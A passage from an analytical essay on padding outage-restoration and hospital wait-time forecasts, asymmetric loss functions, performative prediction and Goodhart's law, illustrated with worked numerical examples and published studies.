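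The dissertation also finds that disconfirmation and satisfaction are very closely related. Some of the questions researchers use make this unsurprising. *Quantification and Moderator Analysis of Different Types of Disconfirmation Scales*, an appendix to the published meta-analysis, quotes items such as one about whether an airline had dealt with a problem "much better than I expected". Someone who agrees with that has practically said they were satisfied, so a strong correlation between such answers and satisfaction is weak evidence that errors cause dissatisfaction.

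The best reply is that dissatisfaction is itself a harm. A household that spends the evening watching the clock after the announced time has passed is worse off, even if it loses no food and changes no plans, and decision value doesn't include that harm. The sense of a broken promise that Caruelle and colleagues measured is a real grievance, and only customers can report it.

That reply works well for a checkout queue, where customers have few decisions to make and the main concern is how the wait feels. It works much less well for a power outage, where a customer can be pleasantly surprised after already making an expensive mistake. The utility would have to ask customers directly what they did because of the announced time, what it cost them, and whether they would have done it if they had known the actual time. Economists already collect related data. Berkeley Lab (2023) and ComEd, an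 Exelon company, used customer surveys and regional economic data to estimate the cost of outages lasting one, three and 14 days. Those estimates cover the cost of losing power but not of being told the wrong time. A similar survey could ask about both.

Differences between industries already cast doubt on the remaining premise, that one curve can represent everyone. In Anderson's data, performing worse than expected hurt satisfaction most for products and less for retailers. The asymmetry can also depend on what is being rated. According to Rice Business, oil and gas customers punish poor communication more than they reward good communication, while for sustainability the reward is larger. Users of the same service can differ at least as much, especially when they use the forecast for different purposes.

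### What emergency patients do with a waiting time

In *Availability of Emergency Department Wait Times Information*, Calder-Sprackman, Kwok and colleagues (2021) asked 240 patients in Ottawa what they wanted to know. About 81% wanted waiting times before they came to the hospital, and 90% wanted them in the waiting room. The information would help them manage commitments such as childcare, work and transport, according to 86%. About 60% said they would go to the hospital with the shortest wait, and 19% said they would be more likely to leave without seeing a doctor if the wait was long.

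The survey didn't ask whether patients would rather have a forecast that was too short or too long, and the answer depends on how they use it. A forecast that is too short is worse for a father who has to arrange for someone to collect his children, while one that is too long is worse for a patient deciding whether to go home, because she might leave just before her turn.

A patient choosing between two hospitals needs both to pad their wait forecasts by the same amount. Suppose the typical wait is two hours at one hospital and two and a half at the other. If the first pads its forecast to three hours and the second doesn't pad, a patient who follows the posted times will choose the slower hospital. She will be seen on time there and may not realize she chose badly, so her satisfaction rating won't reflect the error.

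In Geneva, two thirds of patients were interested in waiting somewhere other than the waiting room. Patients who wait elsewhere could miss their turn if the forecast overestimates the wait, a risk that those in the waiting room don't face. The hospital could therefore change its patients' asymmetry ratio by letting them leave and texting them when their turn is near.

Patients also disagree about what wait is acceptable. In Ottawa, about a third considered anything under an hour reasonable, and another third anything under two hours. Around 12% would accept up to three hours, and 8% said they would wait as long as it took.

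### Two groups, one announcement

In the power outage example, a utility that averages the loss over households with different asymmetry ratios can arrive at a forecast that is best for none of them. If half the households have a ratio of 2, like the family with the relatives, and half have a ratio of 20, like the person on oxygen, the best forecast is 6.6 hours for the first group and 18.3 hours for the second. If each hour that power returns before the forecast time adds 1 unit of loss for every household, each hour after it adds 11 units on average, and minimizing the average loss gives a forecast of 6 × ln 12 ≈ 14.9 hours.

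| Published forecast | Average loss, ratio 2 | Average loss, ratio 20 | Average loss, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 hours | 6.6 | 42.6 | 24.6 |
| 14.9 hours | 10.4 | 19.4 | 14.9 |
| 18.3 hours | 13.1 | 18.3 | 15.7 |

The compromise forecast of 14.9 hours is not the best one for any household. Compared with each group's own best forecast, it raises the loss by 6% for the cautious group and by 58% for the other group. The averaged ratio of 11 does not describe a typical customer, because no customer has that ratio.

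Even this compromise assumes that an hour early is equally bad for every household, and the two ratios don't justify that assumption. A household may have a ratio of 20 because being caught without oxygen is dangerous, or because its relatives live next door and leaving is almost no trouble. If instead an hour late is equally bad for every household, and the cautious ones mind an hour early less, the average early penalty is 0.275 times the late penalty, and the best single forecast is 9.2 hours.

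So the same two ratios can justify a return time of 9:12 pm or of nearly 3 am. To choose between these times, the utility has to know how badly each group is hurt, in units that can be compared across groups. Ratings out of ten don't provide this, because a drop from 8 to 6 may mean a ruined dinner for one person and a medical emergency for another.

### Publishing more than one time

The utility can avoid much of this problem by publishing several quantiles and letting each household choose. The later version of Exelon's model already estimates the 50%, 83% and 90% quantiles. In the running example, a customer might read that half of outages like this one end by 4:10 pm, five in six by 10:45 pm and nine in ten by 1:49 am.

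If every household picks the time that suits it best, the group with a ratio of 2 uses 4:10 pm, and its average loss falls from 10.4 to 7.2. The cautious group uses 1:49 am, the latest of the three times, but this is still too early for it, so its loss rises slightly, from 19.4 to 20.4. Replacing the 90% quantile with the 95% quantile, 5:58 am, would lower the cautious group's loss to 18.3. The average over both groups would then be 12.7, close to the 12.4 that the utility could achieve with a separate forecast for each group.

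Labelling forecasts with percentages works only if the percentages are right. Bogireddy and colleagues report that 87% of all test outages ended before the model's main forecast, reasonably close to the 83% that a ratio of 5 implies. But the uneven results on the first version's test storms suggest that a "five in six" label could be accurate over a year and still be badly wrong for a particular storm.

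Households may well misread the times. Even a single number can be ambiguous. In the Ottawa survey, 63% of patients understood "wait time" as the time from arrival until they saw the emergency doctor, and the rest chose other definitions. With a range such as "4:10 pm to 1:49 am", one outage in ten lasts past the later time, but some customers would probably treat that time as a promise, given how Caruelle and colleagues' participants reacted to a missed estimate.

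Others might take the middle of the range and plan for 9 pm. A household with a ratio of 20 would then have an average loss of 31, much worse than the 19.4 it would have had with the single compromise. Misreading the range could therefore do the most harm to the people with the most to lose from a late return.

A utility could instead let customers enter the time that matters to them. The family with the relatives would enter 10 pm and learn that there is an 81% chance of power by then. It would still have to judge whether 81% is good enough, but it would weigh its own food and hotel bill, and the utility would not need to know the family's ratio.

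## Forecasts that change the expectations they are judged by

A utility that adopts a loss function derived from customer ratings will announce different restoration times, and customers will judge the next outage against them. But those ratings came from people who had heard the old estimates. If customers measure lateness from the announced time, the new estimates change what they count as late, and the loss function may no longer apply.

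Ma, Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Improving outpatient satisfaction by extending expected waiting time*, show this on a small scale. They asked 233 students in Shanghai to imagine a hospital visit and rate it from 0 to 100. All the students read that they expected to wait an hour and a half. About half of them then read that the hospital was crowded, which raised the expected wait to two and a half hours. Their average ratings were:

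| Actual wait | Expected 1.5 hours | Expected 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 76.5 | 80.9 |
| 2 hours | 50.1 | 66.7 |
| 3 hours | 38.0 | 41.9 |

The warning alone added almost 17 points to the rating of a two-hour wait. The other two gains were small enough to be chance. The table also contains two tolerance curves, one for each expectation. Being half an hour early scored 76.5 with the short expectation and 66.7 with the long one, and being half an hour late scored 50.1 and 41.9. Going from early to late lowered the score by about 25 points on both curves, but the curve for the long expectation is eight to ten points lower. A loss that depends only on the error cannot represent that difference.

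The longer expectation scored higher in every row, so the experiment gives a hospital no reason to stop padding its wait estimates. In *How to adjust the expected waiting time to improve patient's satisfaction?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) looked for a limit to this padding with 297 patients at an eye hospital in Hangzhou. The patients imagined a 90-minute wait that the hospital had first announced as 60 minutes. Five of the six groups also read a revised announcement.

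| Revised announcement | "Very satisfied" | "Satisfied" or "very satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69% |
| 70 minutes | 44% | 91% |
| 80 minutes | 26% | 91% |
| 90 minutes | 69% | 88% |
| 100 minutes | 63% | 94% |
| 110 minutes | 47% | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that satisfaction is highest when the announcement matches the wait. This holds for the top category alone, but ten minutes of padding does better if "satisfied" is also counted. With about 50 patients per group, neither lead is strong evidence. Twenty minutes of padding looks worse than ten on both measures. A real hospital can't announce exactly 90 minutes because it doesn't know how long the wait will be, and that uncertainty is the main reason to pad.

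### The emergency-department experiment

In *Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments*, Ansari, Debo and colleagues (2022) tested padded wait predictions on real patients. They built a model that predicts each patient's wait and connected it to the electronic records of the emergency department at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago. Patients heard the median, 70th percentile or 90th percentile of their predicted wait, or no prediction.

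The groups apparently came from successive weeks. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Boosting Patient Satisfaction in the Emergency Department*, staff announced no wait time in the first week, the model's estimate in the second, and longer times in the third and fourth. Because each policy ran for one week, a short-staffed week or a wave of flu would affect a single group and look like an effect of the announcement.

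The same account describes the padding as "20 percent" and "40 percent", far less than the paper describes. In the running example, the 70% quantile is 74% longer than the median, while an announcement 20% longer than the median is only at the 56% quantile. The account most likely turned percentile points into percentages, since the 70% and 90% quantiles are 20 and 40 points above the median.

Telling patients the median wait made no detectable difference compared with telling them nothing. Announcing the 70th or 90th percentile raised satisfaction, and the 70th raised it more. Tuck School of Business' *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments* puts the average gain from announcing a time at 21%, while DePaul University's *Emergency Room Patients' Satisfaction Grows When They Are Given Wait Times*, an earlier account, puts it at 18%. If the 21% is an average over three groups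 of equal size and the median added nothing, the other two announcements must have added a little over 30% each on average. Neither the paper's abstract nor the universities' accounts give the number of patients, the gain for each announcement or a margin of error, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence is that the 70th percentile works better than the 90th.

The null result for the median suggests that the gain in this experiment came from the padding and not from the information. Caruelle and colleagues' shoppers liked having an estimate when it was accurate, but half of the patients who hear a correct median will wait longer than they were told.

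*Managing patient expectations at emergency department triage* (Shah, Patel and colleagues, 2015), an earlier hospital study, found no such gain. It compared 887 questionnaires from before a hospital began announcing waits with 322 from afterwards. Nurses read the announced time from a chart with 210 entries, one for each combination of urgency, weekday and time of day. Each entry was the historical average plus one standard deviation, rounded up. For an exponential distribution, the average plus one standard deviation is the 86% quantile, so the announced times were heavily padded. The share of patients who rated their wait "very good" fell from 49.8% to 48.1%, a difference well within what chance would produce.

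The chart may explain the disappointing result. A patient who arrived on a Monday afternoon with a moderately urgent problem heard "175 minutes" whether the waiting room was full or empty. Patients who had received an estimate in either period were more satisfied than those who hadn't, but nurses may have had more time to explain things on quiet days.

### The ratio behind the peak

If the 70th percentile really is the best announcement, the asymmetry ratio should be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, compared with Exelon's 5. In the running example, a ratio of 2.3 gives a forecast of 7.2 hours, so for an outage that began at noon, the utility would announce a restoration time of 7:13 pm instead of 10:45 pm.

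The experiment doesn't show which of those times is better, because it tested only three percentiles. If satisfaction rises to a single peak and then falls, a best result at the 70th percentile shows only that the peak lies between the 50th and the 90th. Those limits correspond to ratios of 1 and 9, and Exelon's ratio of 5 is well within that range. The corresponding announced times are 4:10 pm and 1:49 am.

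The gains at the three points would narrow this down. Suppose the gain was 0% at the median, 33% at the 70th percentile and 30% at the 90th. The last two figures are invented, but they fit the reported average. A parabola through these points peaks near the 78th percentile, which gives a ratio of 3.6. If the last two gains were 43% and 20% instead, the peak would be near the 73rd percentile and the ratio would be 2.7. A different curve through the same points would also move the peak. A later study, however, built a loss around the 70th percentile itself.

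### Hearing a long time and beating it

Ansari and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. The *end effect* comes from comparing the finished wait with the announced one. Because of loss aversion, an hour more than announced counts for more than an hour less, so padding the announcement helps. The *initial effect* comes from hearing the announcement, since a long announced wait disappoints patients at once and while they wait. With enough padding, that disappointment outweighs the pleasure of waiting less than announced.

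A small model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a household's rating out of 100 falls by k points for every hour announced and by 2 points for every hour late, and rises by 1 point for every hour early:

rating = starting value − k × forecast − 2 × hours late + 1 × hours early.

The forecast equals the outcome plus the hours early minus the hours late. Substituting this gives

rating = starting value − k × outcome − (2 − k) × hours late − (k − 1) × hours early.

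If the announcement doesn't affect how long the outage lasts, the utility can influence only the last two terms. For k between 1 and 2, these terms together form an ordinary pinball loss with a ratio of (2 − k)/(k − 1).

| Points lost per announced hour (k) | Asymmetry ratio | Best quantile | Best announcement in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9 | 90% | 1:49 am |
| 1.3 | 2.3 | 70% | 7:13 pm |
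| 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 4:10 pm |

Loss aversion is the same in all three rows, with lateness counting twice as much as earliness. The rows differ only in how much people dislike being told to expect a long outage. If k is below 1, the reward for an early return outweighs the bad news of a longer estimate, so under the model more padding is always better, as it was in the students' ratings. If k is above 2, the best announcement is that the power is coming back immediately.

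A utility that has always announced the same time for similar outages cannot find k from its survey, because the same bad news lowers every rating equally. Whatever k is, the ratings fall by 2 points per hour on the late side and rise by 1 on the early side. Customers who would be happiest with an announced time of 4:10 pm would produce the same tolerance curve as customers who would be happiest with 1:49 am. To tell them apart, the utility has to vary the announcement, as Ansari and colleagues did.

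People's behavior also shows an initial effect. *Delay Information in Virtual Queues*, a randomized experiment on 1,425,745 rides at a ride-hailing company, gave a third of the rides a longer estimate than usual and a third a shorter one, while the actual waits stayed the same. Raising the estimate from two minutes to four made customers 6.2% more likely to give up, raising it from three to five made them 14.1% more likely, and raising it from five to eight made them 19.6% more likely. One extra minute had no effect, because a longer estimate also led to more frequent updates, which made people more patient.

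Customers who give up waiting may never rate the service, so padding a forecast can raise the average rating by driving away the least patient people, without making anybody more satisfied. In an emergency department, people who leave may go without care. Seyed Iravani, one of Ansari's co-authors, warns hospitals not to announce wait times so long that patients consider leaving.

The end effect also shows up in behavior. *Linking Delay Announcements, Abandonment, and Service Time* found that each minute callers waited on the phone beyond the announced time raised the rate at which they hung up by as much as 52%.

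Customers who are given a range still judge their wait against a reference point. Zhang's *Essays on Delay Information in Virtual Queues* reports further ride-hailing experiments in which customers became more likely to give up once their wait passed the lower end of the range. A utility that publishes "4:10 pm to 1:49 am" may therefore start to disappoint people just after 4:10 pm.

### Subtracting the padding

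Padding an estimate raises satisfaction only while people believe the estimate. Laurens Debo, who also worked on the experiment, concedes in the Tuck article that patients will eventually figure it out. If a hospital always adds 30 minutes, patients can subtract them, and the strategy becomes "moot". His group has started to study announcements without padding.

A utility might announce the 5/6 quantile, 10:45 pm, when the median is 4:10 pm. In the first storm, households take the announcement literally. After each storm, they notice half of the padding they had previously missed and subtract it the next time. The utility can keep announcing 10:45 pm, or announce later times so that households still expect 10:45 pm.

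| Storm | Households expect, if the utility keeps announcing 10:45 pm | Share whose power returns later than they expect | Announcement needed to keep them expecting 10:45 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:45 pm | 17% | 10:45 pm |
| 2 | 7:27 pm | 29% | 2:03 am |
| 3 | 5:48 pm | 38% | 5:21 am |
| 4 | 4:59 pm | 44% | 8:38 am |

If the utility does not change how it makes its announcements, the share of disappointed households rises towards the 50% it would have had by announcing the median. If it adjusts to households' changing expectations instead, the announced outage grows by 3.3 hours with each storm, indefinitely, even though actual outages have not become longer. A family that has just moved to town would then take an announced time of 8:38 am literally and book a hotel.

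The survey results would encourage the utility to keep padding its forecasts. Suppose households have learned to expect power at 4:10 pm when the utility forecasts 10:45 pm, and it returns at 7 pm. The utility records an over-prediction of almost four hours, but the household feels that the power was almost three hours late and gives a low rating. An analyst who plots ratings against the published error will find that satisfaction starts to fall when power returns less than 6.6 hours before the forecast time, and would naturally conclude that customers want still more padding.

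Subtracting the usual padding also fails when the padding varies. The repair that will certainly take between 3 and 5 hours gets only 40 minutes of padding, so a household used to subtracting 6.6 hours would get a negative repair time. Even households that notice the error can't recover the median, because they can't tell from the announcement how uncertain the utility was.

It is less clear whether users learn this way. The most relevant evidence comes from two call centers of an Israeli bank, where researchers varied whether callers heard an expected wait and how accurate it was. *The Reference Effect of Delay Announcements* infers each caller's reference point from when they hung up, and finds that accurate announcements can shift it. According to a summary in *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements*, by Park, Ouyang and colleagues, callers used the average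 delay they had experienced as their reference point when announcements were inaccurate. Debo expects patients to do roughly the same. But nobody can observe a reference point directly, and the researchers' model assumes that customers learn from call to call, so the study is better evidence of what customers learn than of whether they learn at all.

A clinic's text messages provide a weaker hint. Adding a line about the long wait for another appointment reduced missed appointments by 28.6%, and *Nudging Patient Choice* reports a stronger effect on patients who were less familiar with the provider. Experienced patients may have learned to discount such messages, or may already have known about the wait. Neither study tests whether people learn to subtract a regular margin.

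Whether people learn that a forecast is padded probably depends on how often they see it. A commuter sees several arrival estimates a day, whereas a household may go years between long outages and an emergency patient may never return. The Tuck article notes that airlines have padded their schedules for some time. This suggests that padding can last, but not that passengers still believe the schedules. The Chicago experiment can't settle whether the gains from padding last, because it used each announcement for only a week. Few patients could have heard the same padding twice, so the gains it found come mostly from first encounters.

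### When the announcement changes the wait

Announcing an estimated wait changes how people feel about waiting. It can also change the wait itself, because people who see a long estimate may go elsewhere or stay at home.

Strobel (2024), in *Who responds to longer wait times?*, measured this using the predicted waiting times that a hospital group publishes online. An earlier version, *Waiting for Dr. Godot* (2023), identifies the group as Niagara Health in Ontario. The group rounds its predictions before displaying them, so two nearly identical predictions on either side of a cut-off can look quite different to patients. Strobel compared such cases and found that another 30 minutes on the display reduced the number of people waiting by 15% at urgent care centers and by 2% at emergency departments within three hours. The people who stayed away were healthier on average, but at very long displayed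 waits, sicker patients stayed away too.

A padded announcement can therefore contribute to its own error, because it keeps some patients away and those who come wait less. When patients choose among several hospitals, an announcement at one also changes the wait at the others. *The Impact of Delay Announcements on Hospital Network Coordination and Waiting Times*, by Dong, Yom-Tov and Yom-Tov, found that patients do choose among hospitals.

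For each public emergency department, Hong Kong publishes the 95th percentile of the waits recorded in the past three hours, updated every 15 minutes. This pads the estimate heavily: in 2019 the average wait across the city was 80 minutes, while the 95th percentile for the whole year was 281 minutes. Forecasting the 95th percentile implies a quantile loss that penalizes underestimating a wait 19 times as heavily as overestimating it by the same amount.

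Park and colleagues used more than 1.3 million visits to estimate how many patients act on announced waiting times. The published version, *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements*, puts the share at 3.1%. Those patients would travel an extra 4.8 km to save an hour of waiting. In a simulation, raising the share to 15% and basing the announcement on the past hour instead of the past three reduced the average wait by 4.6% and the number of people who left without seeing a doctor by 8.5%. Announcing the median instead of the 95th percentile helped further.

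Having more people read the displayed wait time does not always help, because the figure describes patients who have already been seen. Suppose hospital A shows a short wait and everyone with the app goes there. The queue at A grows, but the display takes time to update, so people keep coming. Eventually A shows a long wait and the crowd switches to hospital B.

Zou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Impact of announced wait time information on emergency department overcrowding mitigation* (2026), simulated this for three hospitals on Hong Kong Island, using records of 317,519 visits. About a third of the patients arrived by ambulance and could not choose a hospital. The rest either went to the nearest one or picked the one with the shortest combined travel time and announced wait. The average wait was 78 minutes without announcements and 56 minutes when everyone who could choose used a perfect forecast.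 Forecasts from linear regression and a neural network reduced the wait almost as much.

Hong Kong's 95th percentile had very different effects. When 10% of the patients who could choose followed it, the average wait fell by 9%. Beyond about 20%, more followers made crowding worse, and when every patient who could choose followed it, the average wait was 96% longer than with no announcement, or roughly two and a half hours.

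Padding only partly explains the longer waits. An unpadded average of the past three hours also made waits longer when enough people used it, so stale information must cause much of the increase. The simulated patients were also unusually willing to act on the forecasts. They would cross the island to save a minute, although Zou and colleagues ran further simulations in which patients required a saving of 15 or 30 minutes. Only about 3% of real patients in Hong Kong respond to the forecasts, well below the level at which waits would get longer. The results are a warning against advertising the current system more widely.

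### Training on data the forecast has changed

The forecasting errors in Zou and colleagues' simulation also depended on how many people used the forecast. As use increased, the root-mean-squared error of the 95th percentile first fell and then rose, even though the method stayed the same. An evaluation score computed from records collected before anyone saw the forecast can't measure this effect.

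*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) named the general problem and developed a theory of it. In *performative prediction*, the distribution of outcomes depends on which model is in use, whereas in ordinary training it is fixed. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is evaluated on the data it would produce.

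An invented clinic shows why these can differ. Without announcements, its waits follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 90 minutes. Each additional ten minutes in the announced wait deters enough patients to shorten the mean by two minutes. The clinic uses pinball loss that penalizes underestimates five times as heavily as overestimates, so for a given mean, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is ln 6 ≈ 1.79 times that mean.

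With a model trained on the old records, the announced wait is 161 minutes. The mean wait then falls to 58 minutes, so the announced wait is much too long. Retraining on the new records lowers it to 103 minutes, which brings patients back. Further rounds give 124 and 117 minutes before the announced wait settles at 119.

| Announcement | Mean wait it produces | Share who wait longer than announced | Average loss |
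|---|---|---|---|
| 161 minutes (trained on old records) | 58 minutes | 6% | 125 |
| 119 minutes (stable) | 66 minutes | 17% | 119 |
| 133 minutes (optimal) | 63 minutes | 12% | 116 |

When the clinic announces a wait of 119 minutes, the forecast looks optimal in its records. One patient in six waits longer than announced, as a ratio of 5 requires, and retraining does not change the forecast. But announcing 133 minutes gives a lower loss, because it keeps more patients away and the loss counts only those who come. The loss therefore leaves out anyone who needed a doctor but stayed at home because of the announcement.

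Retraining doesn't always converge on a stable forecast. Perdomo and co-authors proved that it does if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss has a suitable shape. Their proof doesn't cover pinball loss, because its sides are straight. In the clinic, retraining would fail to converge if the mean fell by more than about 5.6 minutes for every ten minutes announced, because each new forecast would overshoot by more than the last.

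A utility that refits its tolerance curve after every storm is retraining on ratings that its own announcements helped to shape. If households learn to subtract the padding and the utility still insists on beating their expectations, no announcement is stable, because the utility has to add another 3.3 hours after each new survey.

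## What goes wrong when a proxy score becomes the target

The headline figure in the first version of the Exelon paper came from the *Customer Satisfaction Impact* score, on which 1 means perfect satisfaction. Bogireddy and colleagues calculate it from two counts: the share of outages that outlast the forecast (the under-prediction rate) and the share that end more than 8 hours before it. The 5 and the 2 from the training loss reappear as weights:

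score = 1 − (5 × under-prediction rate + 2 × rate of over-prediction beyond 8 hours) / 7.

Suppose the utility announces, for every outage, that the power will be back in a year. No outage lasts that long, so the first rate is 0. Every outage ends more than 8 hours early, so the second rate is 1. The score is 1 − 2/7 = 0.714. In the later version of the Exelon paper, the best model at the first company scored 0.649, so this useless announcement beats every method the researchers tested there.

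### A good score for a useless forecast

The May 2025 version has the same problem. A score of 0.714 is higher than the average scores of six of the eight competing models, but lower than the new model's average of about 0.84.

One of those competitors came close to the absurd strategy without anybody intending it. ResNet is a standard type of neural network, and LightGBM is a program that builds its predictions from decision trees. For medium storms at the second company, their results were:

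| | ResNet | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Power returned later than forecast | 6% | 30% |
| Power returned more than 8 hours early | 81% | 19% |
| Customer Satisfaction Impact | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Weighted asymmetric error | 2,360 | 963 |
| Root-mean-squared error | 1,337 | 464 |

The two models have equal satisfaction scores, although ResNet's root-mean-squared error was nearly three times as large. Four out of five of ResNet's forecasts were in the range where, according to Exelon's survey, customers become less satisfied.

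The score has this weakness because it counts misses and ignores their size. Power that returns nine hours early gets the same penalty as power that returns a year early. A forecaster who is unsure about an outage can therefore announce "next year" and accept a certain penalty of 2. This scores better than an honest forecast whenever the honest forecast's expected penalty is above 2. For example, if an honest forecast has a 30% chance that power returns late and a 30% chance of being more than 8 hours too long, its expected penalty is 5 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.1.

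In the running example, outages are short enough for an honest forecast to win. In a severe storm, with a mean outage of 24 hours, it doesn't:

| Announcement | Score, mean outage 6 hours | Score, mean outage 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Median | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 5/6 quantile | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| One year | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When outage durations are exponentially distributed with a mean above about 8.7 hours, announcing a longer outage always scores better than announcing a shorter one, so no forecast is best. The incentive to give up on forecasting is strongest in the storms where households most need an estimate.

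The training loss has oddities, including the jump at 8 hours, but its penalty grows with the size of the error in hours. In the running example, announcing a year would carry an average penalty of about 17,500, compared with 11.5 for announcing 8 hours, so no model trained on that loss would learn to announce "next year". The danger arises later, when someone uses the satisfaction score to choose between finished models or settings, or to decide whether a department gets its bonus.

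Bogireddy and colleagues identify the same problem in the later version, and they describe the utilities' own result on the score as "bought with overprediction". They recommend reporting and reading the score only alongside two others. That would expose both the year-long announcement and ResNet. It works for a careful reader comparing models in a table, but a manager still wouldn't know which model to buy when the scores favor different ones. Any rule for choosing between them is a new combined score with its own weights.

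### A loss that took the name of its target

The name "Customer Satisfaction Impact" suggests a measurement of customers, but the formula contains only forecasts and restoration times. Research on hospital waits has used a similar name. *Boosted Generalized Normal Distributions* (Gürlek, de Véricourt and Lee, 2024) predicts the full distribution of each patient's wait at a large American emergency department. Its data cover more than 190,000 visits and include each patient's age, gender, race, main complaint, and times of arrival, treatment and departure, but the paper lists no measure of satisfaction among them.

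To estimate what better forecasts would mean for patients, the researchers relied on the Chicago experiment, in which announcing the 70th percentile raised satisfaction the most. They therefore modeled patients' dissatisfaction as a pinball loss that is lowest at that percentile. Their method's average loss was 0.50, compared with 0.55 for an established machine-learning method, an improvement of 9.4% when calculated from the unrounded losses.

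The new method reduced a pinball loss, calculated for announcements that no patient heard. In the appendix, this is described as a method that "consistently reduces patient dissatisfaction by 8-10%" across a range of percentiles. In the abstract, it is described as a 9% increase in patient satisfaction.

The forecasting improvement is real and useful. But inferring satisfaction from loss requires assuming that the Chicago result holds at another hospital, that the 70th percentile is the true peak and that dissatisfaction rises in a straight line on both sides of it. Even if all of that were true, a 9.4% fall in dissatisfaction would not mean a 9.4% rise in satisfaction. If satisfaction started at 80 out of 100, dissatisfaction would be 20, and reducing it by 9.4% would add 1.9 points to satisfaction, an increase of 2.4%.

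The paper's results also show that average loss is an unreliable measure of dissatisfaction. With the same method and the same patients, the average loss is 0.51 if the hospital targets the 60th percentile and 0.44 if it targets the 80th. This 14% drop follows from a change in the researcher's assumption about patients. Most of it is arithmetic, because the change in weights between those percentiles lowers the minimum achievable pinball loss by 12% for any exponential distribution.

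Renaming a loss in this way is harmless until people stop looking for evidence about satisfaction because they think they already have it.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this version to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and credits Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it a year later.

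The slogan version of Goodhart's law doesn't explain why a measure fails or how to prevent the failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In each, someone has a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and optimizes the proxy until the statistical relationship between the two breaks down.

The **regressional** effect arises because a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest proxy score also means choosing favorable noise. Suppose a utility tests 20 forecasting models on last year's storms. The models' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and luck in the test adds noise with the same standard deviation. The winner will look about 2.6 points better than average, but its expected lead on new storms is only 1.3 points. It is still a good choice. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect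 unavoidable, since every imperfect measure has it. It is also the mildest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, suggests Bayesian reasoning as the remedy, which here means expecting half of the winner's apparent lead to vanish.

In an **extremal** failure, the proxy tracks the goal within the range that somebody checked, but optimization pushes it outside that range. Suppose a survey covers announced restoration times of up to 12 hours, and within that range customers are a little happier with every hour of padding. An optimizer that extrapolates this trend might announce three days, which sends families to hotels. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The analyst may have fitted a straight line to a relationship that was always curved, or the relationship may really change beyond some point, for example once people expect an outage to last overnight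 and leave home. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and points out that extremal failures are harder to foresee. Exelon's satisfaction score has an extremal failure too. Among ordinary forecasts, fewer late returns probably do mean happier customers, but we can't infer from that how customers would react to an announcement of a year.

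**Causal** failures occur when the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other. Customers give higher ratings when power returns earlier than announced, partly because those outages were short, so a utility that produces more early returns by announcing later times gains less satisfaction than the correlation would predict. In the crudest case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the utility changes the number directly, for instance by surveying only customers whose power came back early.

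In an **adversarial** failure, other people respond to the proxy in pursuit of their own goals. Suppose a utility pays repair crews a bonus for each outage that ends before the announced time. Crews may then choose the easy streets first, or log a repair as finished while a few houses are still dark. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *cobra effect*, after a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

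These mechanisms often occur together, and distinguishing them matters mainly because their remedies differ. Testing on more storms would reduce the regressional error in choosing a model, but it would not stop a crew from logging repairs early. It would also make a utility more confident in a correlation that its next announcement will break.

### When more optimization hurts

Optimizing a proxy often works. Meta's upgrade scheduler, for example, was selected using a score that clearly differed from the company's real goal, and it completed more upgrades. Recent mathematical work tries to establish when a proxy stays reliable when optimized.

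In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the gap between the measure and the goal. They prove that the effect of over-optimizing the measure depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how often the gap is extremely large. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when over-optimizing is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful.

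An invented example shows why the tail matters so much. A utility scores thousands of possible ways of announcing restoration times. Their true benefit to households follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each one's score is its true benefit plus an independent gap. The table gives the expected true benefit of a method with a given score, for three kinds of gap:

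| Distribution of the gap | Score of 4 | Score of 10 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the top row, very large gaps are as rare as very large benefits, so a high score is evidence of both. The expected benefit is half the score, however high the score is. An exponential gap has a longer tail, so once the score is high, any further increase almost certainly comes from the gap, and the expected benefit stays at 1.

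The t distribution in the bottom row looks much like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. A score of 20 most likely comes from a method of average quality with one enormous gap. A utility that stopped at a score of 4 would have helped its customers more than one that kept searching until it reached 20. The second and third rows correspond to what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak and the strong law.

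The example assumes that the gap is independent of the benefit, which can easily be false for real scores. Under Exelon's satisfaction score, announcing a longer time eventually makes the forecast less useful and the gap larger, so searching for high scores selects the cases with the largest gaps. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* develops a version of the theory that doesn't assume independence.

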